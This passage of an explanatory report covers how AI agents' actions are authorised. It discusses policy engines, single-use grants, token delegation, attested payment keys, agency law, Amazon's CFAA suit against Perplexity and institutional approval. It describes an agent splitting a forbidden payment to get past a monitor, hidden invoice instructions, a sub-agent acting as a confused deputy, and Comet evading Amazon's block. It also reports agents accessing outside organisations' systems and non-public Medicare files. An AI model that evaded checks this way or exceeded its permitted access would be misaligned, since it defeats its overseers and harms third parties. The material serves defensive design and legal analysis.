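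Finally, an agent can divide a forbidden plan into permitted steps. Suppose payments above €50,000 need the board's approval, and the agent splits a €96,000 purchase into two orders of €48,000, each with its own delivery and invoice. Every statement is true, and the hub allows both payments. A policy that adds up all payments to a supplier over a month would catch this split, but only if someone had anticipated the pattern and written the rule. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests having people review new or unusual patterns.

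The model also doesn't determine which actions are risky enough to need such evidence. Salfeld-Nebgen, who works for metaphora.ai, considers contacting several outside services disproportionate for many routine actions because it takes time and engineering work. He has published a working proof of concept but reports no measurements of its speed or its resistance to attack.

### Policy engines and capabilities

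The hub's policy in these examples is written in Cedar, a language for access rules. Staff at Amazon Web Services developed Cedar and released it as open source (*Cedar*, 2024). Each rule permits or forbids an action, and specifies who and which resource it applies to, and under which conditions. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the policy engine, which is the program that evaluates the rules, allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

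For the purchasing agent, one rule might permit payments of up to €50,000 to registered suppliers, and another might forbid payments to any supplier under investigation. Both rules apply to a payment of €48,000 to a registered supplier under investigation, and the engine refuses it because the prohibition overrides the permission. The engine also refuses a payment if no rule applies to it.

If a rule causes an error, for instance because it refers to a missing value, the engine ignores that rule. This is safe for a "permit" rule, because it can only lead to a refusal, but it can be dangerous for a "forbid" rule. If the supplier's record has no entry for "under investigation", the engine ignores the prohibition and the payment goes through. The company can avoid this by making the "permit" rule require an entry of "no". Salfeld-Nebgen's software example works this way, with all six conditions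 in one "permit" rule. Cedar also has a validator that helps people find mistakes in their rules before using them.

Cedar's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove important properties of the language's design. Cedar rules can also be translated into logical formulas, so a solver can confirm that a tidied-up policy allows exactly the same requests as the original. Progent makes a similar comparison before it accepts a new policy.

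A policy engine's decision applies to one request at one moment. If the engine allows a payment at 10:00 and the agent sends it at 10:20, the amount, the account or the policy may have changed in between. The program that makes the payment needs a way to check that the decision still covers it.

A capability is a protected token that identifies a resource and what its holder may do with it. The bank could issue one that allows a single payment of €48,000 to a particular account. The agent would then not need the company's password, and a hidden instruction could not make it use permissions it had never received. But a thief could use a stolen token unless it was tied to a key that only the agent had. The agent could also use the token twice unless someone recorded which tokens had been used.

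### EBL-Core and permission for one action

EBL-Core, which Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, specifies how to turn a decision into permission for exactly one action. A company could build it from existing parts, such as capabilities for the permission and Cedar for the policies. All four researchers work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, and the tests described below are their own.

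In their example, a company's treasury asks for a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to a recipient called Alice. The agent proposes a transfer of 7,500. It has to fill in every detail that matters, including the account, the network and the maximum fee, because EBL-Core does not accept a proposal with details left open. The proposal then has to satisfy the instruction and two policies:

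| Level | Highest amount | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's instruction | 10,000 | |
| Root policy | 10,000 | Alice is on the approved list, and the balance is sufficient |
| Operational policy | 9,000 | Enough people have approved the transfer |

EBL-Core classifies each piece of required evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and accepts only valid evidence. If two records conflict about whether Alice is on the approved list, the transfer fails.

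The root policy contains rules that lower-level staff cannot override, while the operational policy contains rules that they can change. Let A(K) be the set of actions that the root policy K allows, and A(K, P) the set that remains once the operational policy P applies too. EBL-Core guarantees that

A(K, P) ⊆ A(K).

An action has to satisfy both policies, so every action in A(K, P) satisfies K. If the staff raised the operational limit to 12,000, a transfer of 11,000 would still fail the root policy. The operational policy also must not remove or reinterpret the evidence that the root policy requires. Otherwise, the staff could leave the rule about approved recipients in place but redefine "approved" to include everyone.

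Staff can still raise the operational limit from 9,000 to 9,500 under this guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't show that the root policy is correct or that the right person wrote it. If someone had entered the invented company's board resolution as the root policy, the monitor would have refused the €48,000 payment.

When a proposal passes, EBL-Core produces a record of the decision, which includes hashes of the exact action, the evidence and the circumstances, and the versions of both policies. This record does not authorize the action. A separate step issues a grant, which permits the agent to carry out this action once. Just before the transfer, the program that controls payments checks the grant against the record and the current conditions. If someone has changed the recipient from Alice to Bob, the hash no longer matches and the transfer fails. If either policy has changed, the agent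 has to apply again.

A grant can be used, expire or be revoked, and none of these can be undone. To prevent a system from using a grant twice, EBL-Core requires it to make the final check, mark the grant as used and carry out the transfer in one indivisible step, like the update of the shared daily total described earlier.

Ensuring that a grant leads to exactly one transfer is difficult when the company keeps the grant and the bank makes the transfer. If the company marks the grant as used and the connection then drops, the bank may never receive the request. If the company sends the request first, a crash before it marks the grant could lead to a second transfer. The bank would have to cooperate, for instance by refusing a second request with the same number.

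Requiring an exact match with earlier conditions also makes grants harder to use for accounts with frequent payments. In the example, the recorded conditions include the account's balance and the version number of its ledger. Any other payment from the account changes both, so every unused grant for that account stops working. A company that pays 200 invoices a day from one account would have to obtain and use each grant before requesting the next.

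### What the EBL-Core tests cover

Wu and colleagues wrote a small test program for one kind of financial transfer. It gave the expected decision and reason in all 34 fixed cases, which included badly formed requests, policy violations and faulty evidence. It also passed all 15 checks on how grants are issued and used, which included attempts to use an expired grant or to issue one after a refusal.

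In each of the 100 trials described earlier, one of 32 simultaneous attempts succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it. No transfer took place after a revocation.

A second program checked the decisions. During development, the two programs returned different reasons for rejecting a request with an empty target, and Wu and colleagues corrected the discrepancy. But they wrote both programs themselves, and both programs use the same code to compute hashes, so the check could miss an error in that code. Wu and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the specification can be implemented, not that it is ready for real payments.

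They acknowledge that EBL-Core cannot show whether the recorded instruction matches what the person wanted, whether the evidence is true, or whether a permitted transfer has the intended result. It also cannot establish complete mediation.

### Passing permission to a sub-agent

Suppose a purchasing agent is allowed to pay any registered supplier up to €50,000, and it asks a sub-agent to pay one printing firm. The sub-agent should receive no more permission than the purchasing agent has, and preferably much less, such as permission to make one payment of up to €2,000 to that firm before 17:00 today.

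Capability systems can enforce this without asking the bank to issue a new token each time. Macaroons, a type of token that Wu and colleagues mention, carry a list of conditions. They use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the key. The bank has a secret key k and starts with

t₀ = Hash(k, identifier).

Anyone who holds the token can add a condition by computing

tᵢ = Hash(tᵢ₋₁, conditionᵢ),

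with the previous value as the key. The purchasing agent adds "only the printing firm", "at most €2,000" and "before 17:00", and passes on the conditions and the final value t₃. The sub-agent can add a fourth condition, but it cannot remove the third, because it would need t₂ and cannot work that out from t₃. When the token comes back, the bank recomputes the chain from k and checks every condition.

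This restricts each sub-agent separately but not their combined spending, as with the two monitors that each kept their own daily total. To cap the combined spending, either the purchasing agent has to divide its limit among its sub-agents, or the bank has to keep one total for all tokens that come from the same original.

A sub-agent can also get around its limits by persuading the purchasing agent to act for it. A sub-agent misled by a malicious email might report that the printing firm urgently needs €40,000. The purchasing agent reads this report as ordinary text and may request the payment under its own, wider permission. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its powers a confused deputy. The monitor therefore has to apply the same checks to the purchasing agent's request whether or not a sub-agent was involved.

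Delegation becomes harder to control when the sub-agent belongs to another organisation. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations follow agreed rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. In the first situation, the company can shut down a sub-agent. In the other two, it may have to rely on the token's conditions and on the bank to enforce them.

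### Tying payment permission to attested software

A key works equally well for an honest agent and for one that someone has secretly modified. *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* (Hawkins, 2026) proposes limiting a payment key to software that a TEE has identified. Hawkins submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual draft, without the IETF's endorsement. He withdrew it on 27 August 2026 in *Notice of Discontinuation*, explaining that work on its ideas had moved to SCITT, an IETF working group on transparency, and to groups working on x402, a payment protocol that agents use. Hawkins has a commercial interest in the approach because he runs a payment service whose key was created in an Intel TDX environment.

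He argues that an agent's reputation is a poor substitute for attestation. He cites a study of public agent registries on three blockchains. On one of the three, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never made a payment, and these reviewers wrote 94.9 per cent of the reviews. Changing an agent's reputation score cost a median of $0.0027, while the median agent payment was $0.70.

In the draft, the principal, or an operator acting for it, issues a signed "authorization scope". The scope names the agent's key, the expected measurement of its software, an expiry time and the spending limits. The limit on total spending has to cover a rolling period. A daily limit that resets at midnight, like the one described earlier, would let the purchasing agent make two payments of €48,000 at 23:50 and two more at 00:10. With a limit of €100,000 in any 24 hours, the third payment would fail.

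So that there is only one total, the scope also has to name a single payment executor, such as the bank, to keep it. Before each payment, the executor makes nine checks:

| What the executor checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The attestation report is new and valid | The report is from yesterday |
| The key in the report is the one in the scope | The agent uses another key |
| The key was created in the TEE and can never leave it | An employee imported the key |
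| The measurement matches the scope | Someone has modified the agent |
| The key signed the payee, amount and payment number, and the number is new | The agent sends the same payment twice |
| The payment is within the limits | The agent requests €60,000 |
| The scope has not expired | The scope ended last week |
| The scope is in a transparency log, and its issuer may spend from the account | Someone issues a scope for another company's account |
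| No later statement has replaced or withdrawn the scope | The company withdrew the scope an hour ago |

If the executor cannot complete one of the first eight checks, it must refuse the payment. If the log doesn't respond during the ninth, the executor refuses by default, but the issuer can choose in advance to have it wait or to let payments continue until the scope expires. Hawkins prefers short expiry times to withdrawals, because a withdrawal works only if the message reaches the executor. With an expiry time, the issuer only has to stop renewing the scope.

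If other software can use the key, the checks do not show that the approved program made the payment decision. If the measured program signed any request from an unmeasured agent, every check could succeed even though the approved program had not made the decision. Hawkins therefore requires the measured program to apply its own authorisation checks before it signs.

Even then, he warns, attestation shows only that the approved code is running, not that it is correct. He says the central misuse of such a system is to confuse the two. The invoice with hidden instructions, for example, could pass all nine checks. Signed statements like those Salfeld-Nebgen proposes could stop that payment, because they concern the order and not the software.

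The eighth check is the hardest to automate. The transparency log shows who issued a scope, but not whether that person may commit the money in the account. Hawkins requires every executor to have a procedure for checking this, and to refuse payment if it has none, but he leaves the procedure to each payment system. For the invented company, the bank would have to find out that the finance director cannot commit more than €25,000 alone.

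## Legal authority for what an agent does

If the bank pays the €48,000 without finding this out, the company may try to recover the money, or the supplier may insist that the order stands. Agency law, which deals with people who act for others, governs such disputes. US lawyers call the person who acts an "agent", but "representative" avoids confusion with software agents.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

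*Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, describes several ways a representative's act can bind a principal.

A representative has actual authority to take an action if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has told or shown them, that the principal wants them to take it. If a board resolution lets a director commit the company to €25,000, the director has actual authority up to that amount. Authority can also be implied. For example, someone hired to run a warehouse can usually order pallets without asking.

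A representative has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes that the representative has authority, and this belief comes from something the principal said or did. A clerk does not create apparent authority by falsely telling a supplier that he is head of purchasing, but it may well exist if the company's website gives him that title. Private limits on a representative's powers do not affect a third party who had no reason to know of them.

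A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, either expressly or through conduct such as keeping goods the agent bought. The law then treats the act as authorised from the start. The principal normally has to know the important facts, and it can't keep the goods while refusing to pay for them.

### Why US law treats software as an instrument

Under the Restatement, only persons, including organisations such as companies, can be principals or representatives, so a computer program can be neither. Programs are instruments of the people who use them, and a malfunction has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other tool, even if nobody foresaw it. A representative agrees to act for the principal, owes it loyalty and may have to pay damages, whereas a program cannot agree to anything and has no money.

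The purchasing agent therefore has no legal authority of its own. The questions are whether its acts count as the company's and whether the person who deployed it had the power to do so.

This can be stricter for the company than agency law. A company can refuse to pay for €60,000 of paper ordered by an employee who had no actual or apparent authority. If its software places the order, the order probably counts as the company's own act, so the company can't avoid paying by arguing that the software exceeded its authority. It would have to rely on other rules, such as those on mistakes in contracts.

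The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA, 1999), a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, takes the same view. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but the drafters' comments call such a program a tool of the person who uses it. The comments also allow for the possibility that programs might one day act autonomously, and they leave courts room to interpret the definition accordingly.

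Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button that they know will complete a purchase. These rules address the objection that a contract requires agreement and software cannot agree.

Section 14 does not determine whose contract it is. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which according to the comments includes acts of the person's electronic agents. The other party can prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure identifies the sender. A supplier could therefore use a log or an attestation report to show that an order came from the company's system.

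The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. The rule applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which other law determines.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), prepared by a United Nations commission on trade law, has no force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Without such an agreement, an action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The model law also limits when the other party may rely on an unexpected action. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 4,800 printers instead of 48. The supplier may not rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

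German courts reach a similar result through the rules on declarations of intent. In 2012, the Federal Court of Justice decided a case in which a customer booked two flights online and entered "still unknown" as the second passenger's name. The airline's system accepted the booking. The court held that a declaration comes from the person or company using a computer system, not from the system. The declaration's meaning depends on how a human recipient could reasonably understand it, not on how the software would process it.

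### California's rule on autonomous AI

Contract law determines which promises bind a company, but an agent can also harm people who have no contract with the company. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose hidden text in an email leads the purchasing agent to publish a supplier's trade secrets, and the supplier sues the company in California. Under AB 316, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision alone. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, that something else caused the loss, or that another party shares the fault. AB 316 does not create a new ground for suing, so the supplier has to prove that the company is liable under existing law.

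Logs are useful on these remaining points. The company might use a log to show that its monitor ran and that the email contained a new kind of attack. The supplier might use the same log to show that the monitor had flagged ten similar emails and nobody had responded.

### Who is bound by the €48,000 invoice

The monitor enforced its policy correctly, but the finance director had no actual authority to approve the payment alone because of the board's €25,000 limit. The director also could not give the company's software a permission the director did not have.

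The supplier may still be entitled to the money. If the board itself had approved the order, the company owed €48,000 regardless of what the payment policy allowed. In that case, the payment settled a debt, and the company has only an internal complaint about how its director set the limit.

If the director placed the order alone, the supplier has to rely on apparent authority. Suppose the company introduced the director to suppliers as the person responsible for purchases, and paid six earlier orders of between €30,000 and €50,000 without objection. Suppose also that the supplier had never seen the board's minutes. A US court would probably hold the company to the order. The supplier's case would be much weaker if it had received a copy of the resolution, or if the order was so unusual that the supplier should have asked questions.

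The board might also ratify the order by keeping the goods after learning what had happened. Automatic payments make this harder to prove, because they can continue for months without any board member knowing. Approving annual accounts that show only total spending is weak evidence that the board knowingly accepted this order.

German law protects the supplier more directly if the director is a registered managing director who may represent a limited company alone. An internal limit then has no effect against outsiders. The company can avoid being bound only in exceptional cases, for instance if the supplier knew the director was misusing the power. EU company law contains the same general rule. For an employee who has only the title of finance director, the result depends on the powers the company granted and those the employee appeared to have.

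The bank's position depends on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business payments in the US. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can generally treat a payment order as the customer's even if nobody authorised it. The technical check then gets its legal force from the statute and the contract. The bank must also follow any written restriction it has agreed with the company, so the company could have protected itself by agreeing a €25,000 limit on payments approved only by the director.

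The company might claim compensation from the director for exceeding the limit, but if the goods were worth €48,000, it may have lost little or nothing.

| Issue in the dispute | What the log and attestation report could prove | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company's system made the payment | Which software ran and which request it approved | The bank's records |
| Which limit applied that day | €50,000, if the measurement covers the policy | |
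| Whether the director had actual authority | Nothing | The board's resolution |
| Whether the supplier could rely on appearances | That the system had approved similar payments before | What the company told the supplier |
| Whether the board ratified the order | At most, that the records were available | Minutes and emails showing what the board knew |

An attestation report might help create apparent authority. If the company sent its suppliers the report and the €50,000 policy to reassure them, a supplier could argue that the company itself had presented orders up to that amount as approved. The report would still not be evidence that the director had actual authority.

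### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

In the invoice example, everyone agrees that the company may use its own bank account. Permission is harder to determine when a customer asks an agent to use a company's website and the company objects, as in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), both by law firms, describe how it shops:

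1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon's servers.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshot and send back instructions.
5. The Assistant carries them out on the page, and the browser sends any resulting request to Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Perplexity also declined to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, a short text that identifies a browser to a website. Identifying the Assistant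 there would have allowed Amazon to block it without blocking ordinary Comet users.

In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of evading identification and putting customers' data at risk, because Perplexity's terms allowed it to collect passwords and payment details. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for instance by not letting customers add products to an existing delivery. Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, the CDAFA.

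Both sides have commercial interests in the result. Perplexity argued that Amazon's real concern was advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see ads. Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026) reports Amazon's reply that its reputation would suffer if customers missed cheaper products or faster delivery. Perplexity's suspicion is understandable, since Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, but a commercial motive does not make Amazon's legal claim wrong.

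On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* quotes her finding that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon's store and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data, but delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The order never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

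### The Ninth Circuit's decision

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Perplexity argued that it had not accessed anything, because none of its computers contacted Amazon's. It also argued that any intention to enter a password-protected page was the user's, because the Assistant was following the user's directions. In its opening brief, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity warned that platforms could otherwise use criminal law to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed what the Assistant did inside protected parts of the store.

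On 4 August, a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. It relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision under which "access" means entering a computer system or a part of it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person. It considered the Assistant a tool and held that the user accessed Amazon's computers with its help. Perplexity had not entered those computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

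The route of the requests mattered because it distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power had its users' consent but still lost because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Power's own systems caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook, without passing through a user's machine. But the panel acknowledged that the Assistant did more than the browser extension in a case involving Meta, where the extension only collected data already sent to the user.

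These technical facts did not settle what "access" means. People could agree that the browser sent the requests and Perplexity's servers chose the next step but still disagree about who had entered Amazon's system, and Judge Chesney and the appeals panel did disagree about that. Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle this either, because both the user and Perplexity control what it does. A complete, attested log of every screenshot and click would have shown more precisely who did what, but the judges would still have had to decide what that meant in law.

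The panel also based its choice on Congress's purpose in writing the CFAA, which was to stop hacking, and on the consequences of a broader reading. The same definition applies in civil and criminal cases, so the panel feared that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity enter the store. Under the rule of lenity, courts interpret unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

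This reasoning is harder to apply under California's CDAFA, which defines "access" to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause input to Amazon's computers. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), the panel accepted that the definition may be broader but still asked who accessed the computer or caused the access, and concluded that it was the user. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because a user and a company can both cause the same input.

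The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, reasoning that users who chose the Assistant would blame it for a poor shopping experience. It thought an injunction would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

### What the ruling left open

The panel found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's store, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, and it did not rule that a customer's permission replaces Amazon's. Judge Chesney's distinction between the two permissions therefore still matters for any agent whose developer does access a website.

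The decision was also preliminary. The judges assessed how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far and said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn that the result could differ if an agent had more autonomy or a company's servers contacted the website directly.

Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, as the panel confirmed in a footnote. Ropes & Gray cite the example of hiQ, a data company that won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn. A court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

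On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, so the decision stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon could show that those servers contacted its store directly, the August decision would lose the fact it most depended on.

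Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message stating that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse uses stored passwords without being able to see them. An attestation report might help test that claim, but Amazon could accept the claim and still refuse to admit the agent.

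At a hearing on 20 November, the judge in the Perplexity case indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger (2026), *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims. The August ruling described an Assistant working through a browser on the user's own machine, so a mobile version that works differently could lead to a different result.

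### Ability without permission

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed systems whose owners had not invited them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. In the other incident, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

In both incidents, the agents were technically able to get in, but that did not mean they had permission. Anthropic could permit its models to attack its own test systems, but not the systems of three other organisations. Whoever was operating the OpenAI agent could not authorise it to open the files unless the body responsible for them had given that person the power to do so.

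An attestation report could have confirmed that the intended model was running throughout such an evaluation. A log might show which systems the model reached and whether anyone had told it to stay within the test. This could matter for liability, because the CFAA requires intentional access, and access caused by a misconfigured test may be accidental. Accidental access can still lead to a civil claim, and in a California lawsuit over resulting harm, the developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously.

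The reasoning in Perplexity's case would probably not help a developer testing its own model. Perplexity could point to a separate user who asked for the purchase and whose browser contacted Amazon, but in a developer's own evaluation, the developer is the user.

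## Institutional approval and the attempt to make authority machine-readable

Courts usually decide questions of permission after something has gone wrong. Organisations that run risky systems want an answer beforehand, so they make someone responsible for giving or refusing approval. The "authorization to operate" that US federal agencies use for their computer systems shows how this decision differs from the technical evidence behind it.

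### The official who accepts the risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018). Assessors examine a system's controls, such as its access rules and logs, and report how well they work. A named senior official, the authorizing official, reads these reports, the security and privacy plans, and a list of weaknesses the agency still has to fix, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

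Suppose a federal agency wants to use a purchasing agent. The assessors confirm that the approved monitor runs in a TEE and enforces the payment limits, but they find that the agent shares a login with the accounts staff. One official might authorise the agent for six months, cap its payments at $10,000, and require a separate login within 60 days. Another might refuse. Both decisions could be proper, because the assessors describe the risk but do not decide how much of it the agency should accept.

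The official is personally accountable for the decision. A representative may prepare it but may not make or sign it, and a contractor cannot hold the role. The authorisation can have an end date, and the official can withdraw it earlier, for instance if monitoring shows that the risk has become unacceptable. The agency then has to stop using the system.

A payment system that is authorised to operate can still make an unlawful payment. Under US federal law, that authorisation doesn't replace certification by a separate officer, who answers for the legality of each payment and may have to repay an improper one.

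Sometimes the law also requires a person to have made the decision. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2018 Australian tax case in which a majority of the court held that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision, because no authorised officer had gone through the mental process of reaching one. An attestation report for the computer could not have met that requirement.

### Autonomous weapons and high-risk AI in the EU

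US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. The officials responsible for policy and for the joint military staff take part both times, joined by the official responsible for research for the first approval and the official responsible for acquisition for the second.

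The evidence includes a legal review and realistic tests of whether the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts to it. The directive exempts some weapons, such as certain human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

The directive covers approval in more detail than the withdrawal of approval. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved, and operators must have clear procedures for deactivating it. Approving a weapon does not approve a particular attack. Blycha and colleagues note that the commander and legal officer still have to judge whether the target is lawful and the expected harm to civilians is proportionate.

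The EU AI Act divides the decision among more parties. It imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, which puts it on the market, has to test and document it. For many high-risk uses, the provider itself then declares that the system complies. For others, an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, has to examine it.

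A high-risk system must record events automatically. The provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The deployer must also give competent people the authority to oversee the system, and those people must be able to disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. Regulators can order a provider to correct the system or take it off the market.

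These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

| | Who decides | Main evidence | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | One named official | Assessors' reports, security plans, list of weaknesses | It expires, or the official withdraws it |
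| Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials, twice | Tests and legal review | A substantial change requires a new review |
| EU AI Act | The provider, sometimes with a notified body, and then the deployer | Technical documents, tests, logs | The deployer suspends use, or the provider or a regulator takes the system off the market |

In all three, evidence informs a decision, but the power to decide comes from a law or an institution's rules.

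### Six premises between a report and a permission

Suppose the invented company wants to show from its attestation report and its logs that it had permitted the €48,000 payment. It needs six premises:

| Premise | What technical evidence can support | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The report is genuine | The signature and certificate chain are valid | Who has custody of the machine |
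| 2. The code is the approved code | The measurement matches the expected one | Who approved that code |
| 3. The code enforces the policy | Inspection, proofs and tests of the monitor | Whether the agent has another route to the bank |
| 4. The action satisfied the policy | A record linking the decision to this payment | Whether the facts used were true |
| 5. The policy's author was entitled to set it | Only that a certain key signed the policy | The board's resolution, the company's constitution and the law |
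| 6. That power was still in force and covered everyone affected | Only that a register shows no withdrawal | Whether the register was right, and what the other parties had agreed to |

Technical evidence strongly supports the first four premises, although each also depends on something outside the machine. Some recent proposals try to strengthen the fourth. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes accepting selected actions only if they come with a proof that they meet a formal specification, so the bank would not have to rely on an action's origin to trust it. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a certificate that combines the decision, any human review and the evidence needed to replay the action. In its tests, the system performed worse without enforceable approvals or protection against altered records. The paper explicitly does not claim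 to solve agent governance.

Both kinds of certificate could be correct for the €48,000 payment, because the payment satisfied the director's policy. The argument fails at the fifth premise because the board had not allowed the €50,000 limit. The signature on the policy shows only that the director set it. *EP Architecture* (2026), an IETF draft and not a standard, makes a similar distinction. An item counts as "verified" once its signature and structure pass the checks, but this does not mean that it has filled an authorisation role.

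A signed copy of the board's resolution would help, but it wouldn't show that the board's members had been validly appointed. Each further signature raises the same question about the signer's authority. Answering it eventually depends on a rule that courts and other institutions accept, such as the company law under which shareholders appoint directors.

The sixth premise concerns time and scope. If the board dismissed the director on Monday and nobody updated the register until Friday, a check on Wednesday would show a power the director no longer had. Even an undisputed power has limits. A board that permits the agent to spend the company's money still cannot permit it to use the bank's website against the bank's terms or to publish a supplier's trade secrets.

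The six premises have to be true together, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for weak evidence for another. If pᵢ is the probability that premise i is true, then

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all six are true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

Suppose an auditor is 99.9 per cent sure of each of the first four premises, 60 per cent sure of the fifth and 95 per cent sure of the sixth. The probability that all six are true is between 54.6 and 60 per cent. Absolute certainty about the first four would raise the lower figure only to 55 per cent, so the auditor would learn far more from reading the board's minutes than from better attestation hardware.

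### Permission that depends on attestation

A payment can be permitted even if unapproved software made it, unless the institution makes attestation a condition of permission. Its board might resolve that the agent may make payments only while it runs approved software in a TEE. If someone then modifies the agent, its permission ends, even if every later payment is genuine and below the limit.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, build such a condition into payments. Their rule has ten parts, all of which must be true before money moves. In shortened form,

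may pay = valid authority ∧ attested agent ∧ current evidence ∧ required approvals ∧ exact match,

where ∧ means "and", and the exact match is between the approved payment and the one sent to the bank. If attestation fails, the agent may not pay. If it succeeds, the agent still needs everything else, including authority that the organisation has given it.

The wording of such a condition matters. The company could choose any of three:

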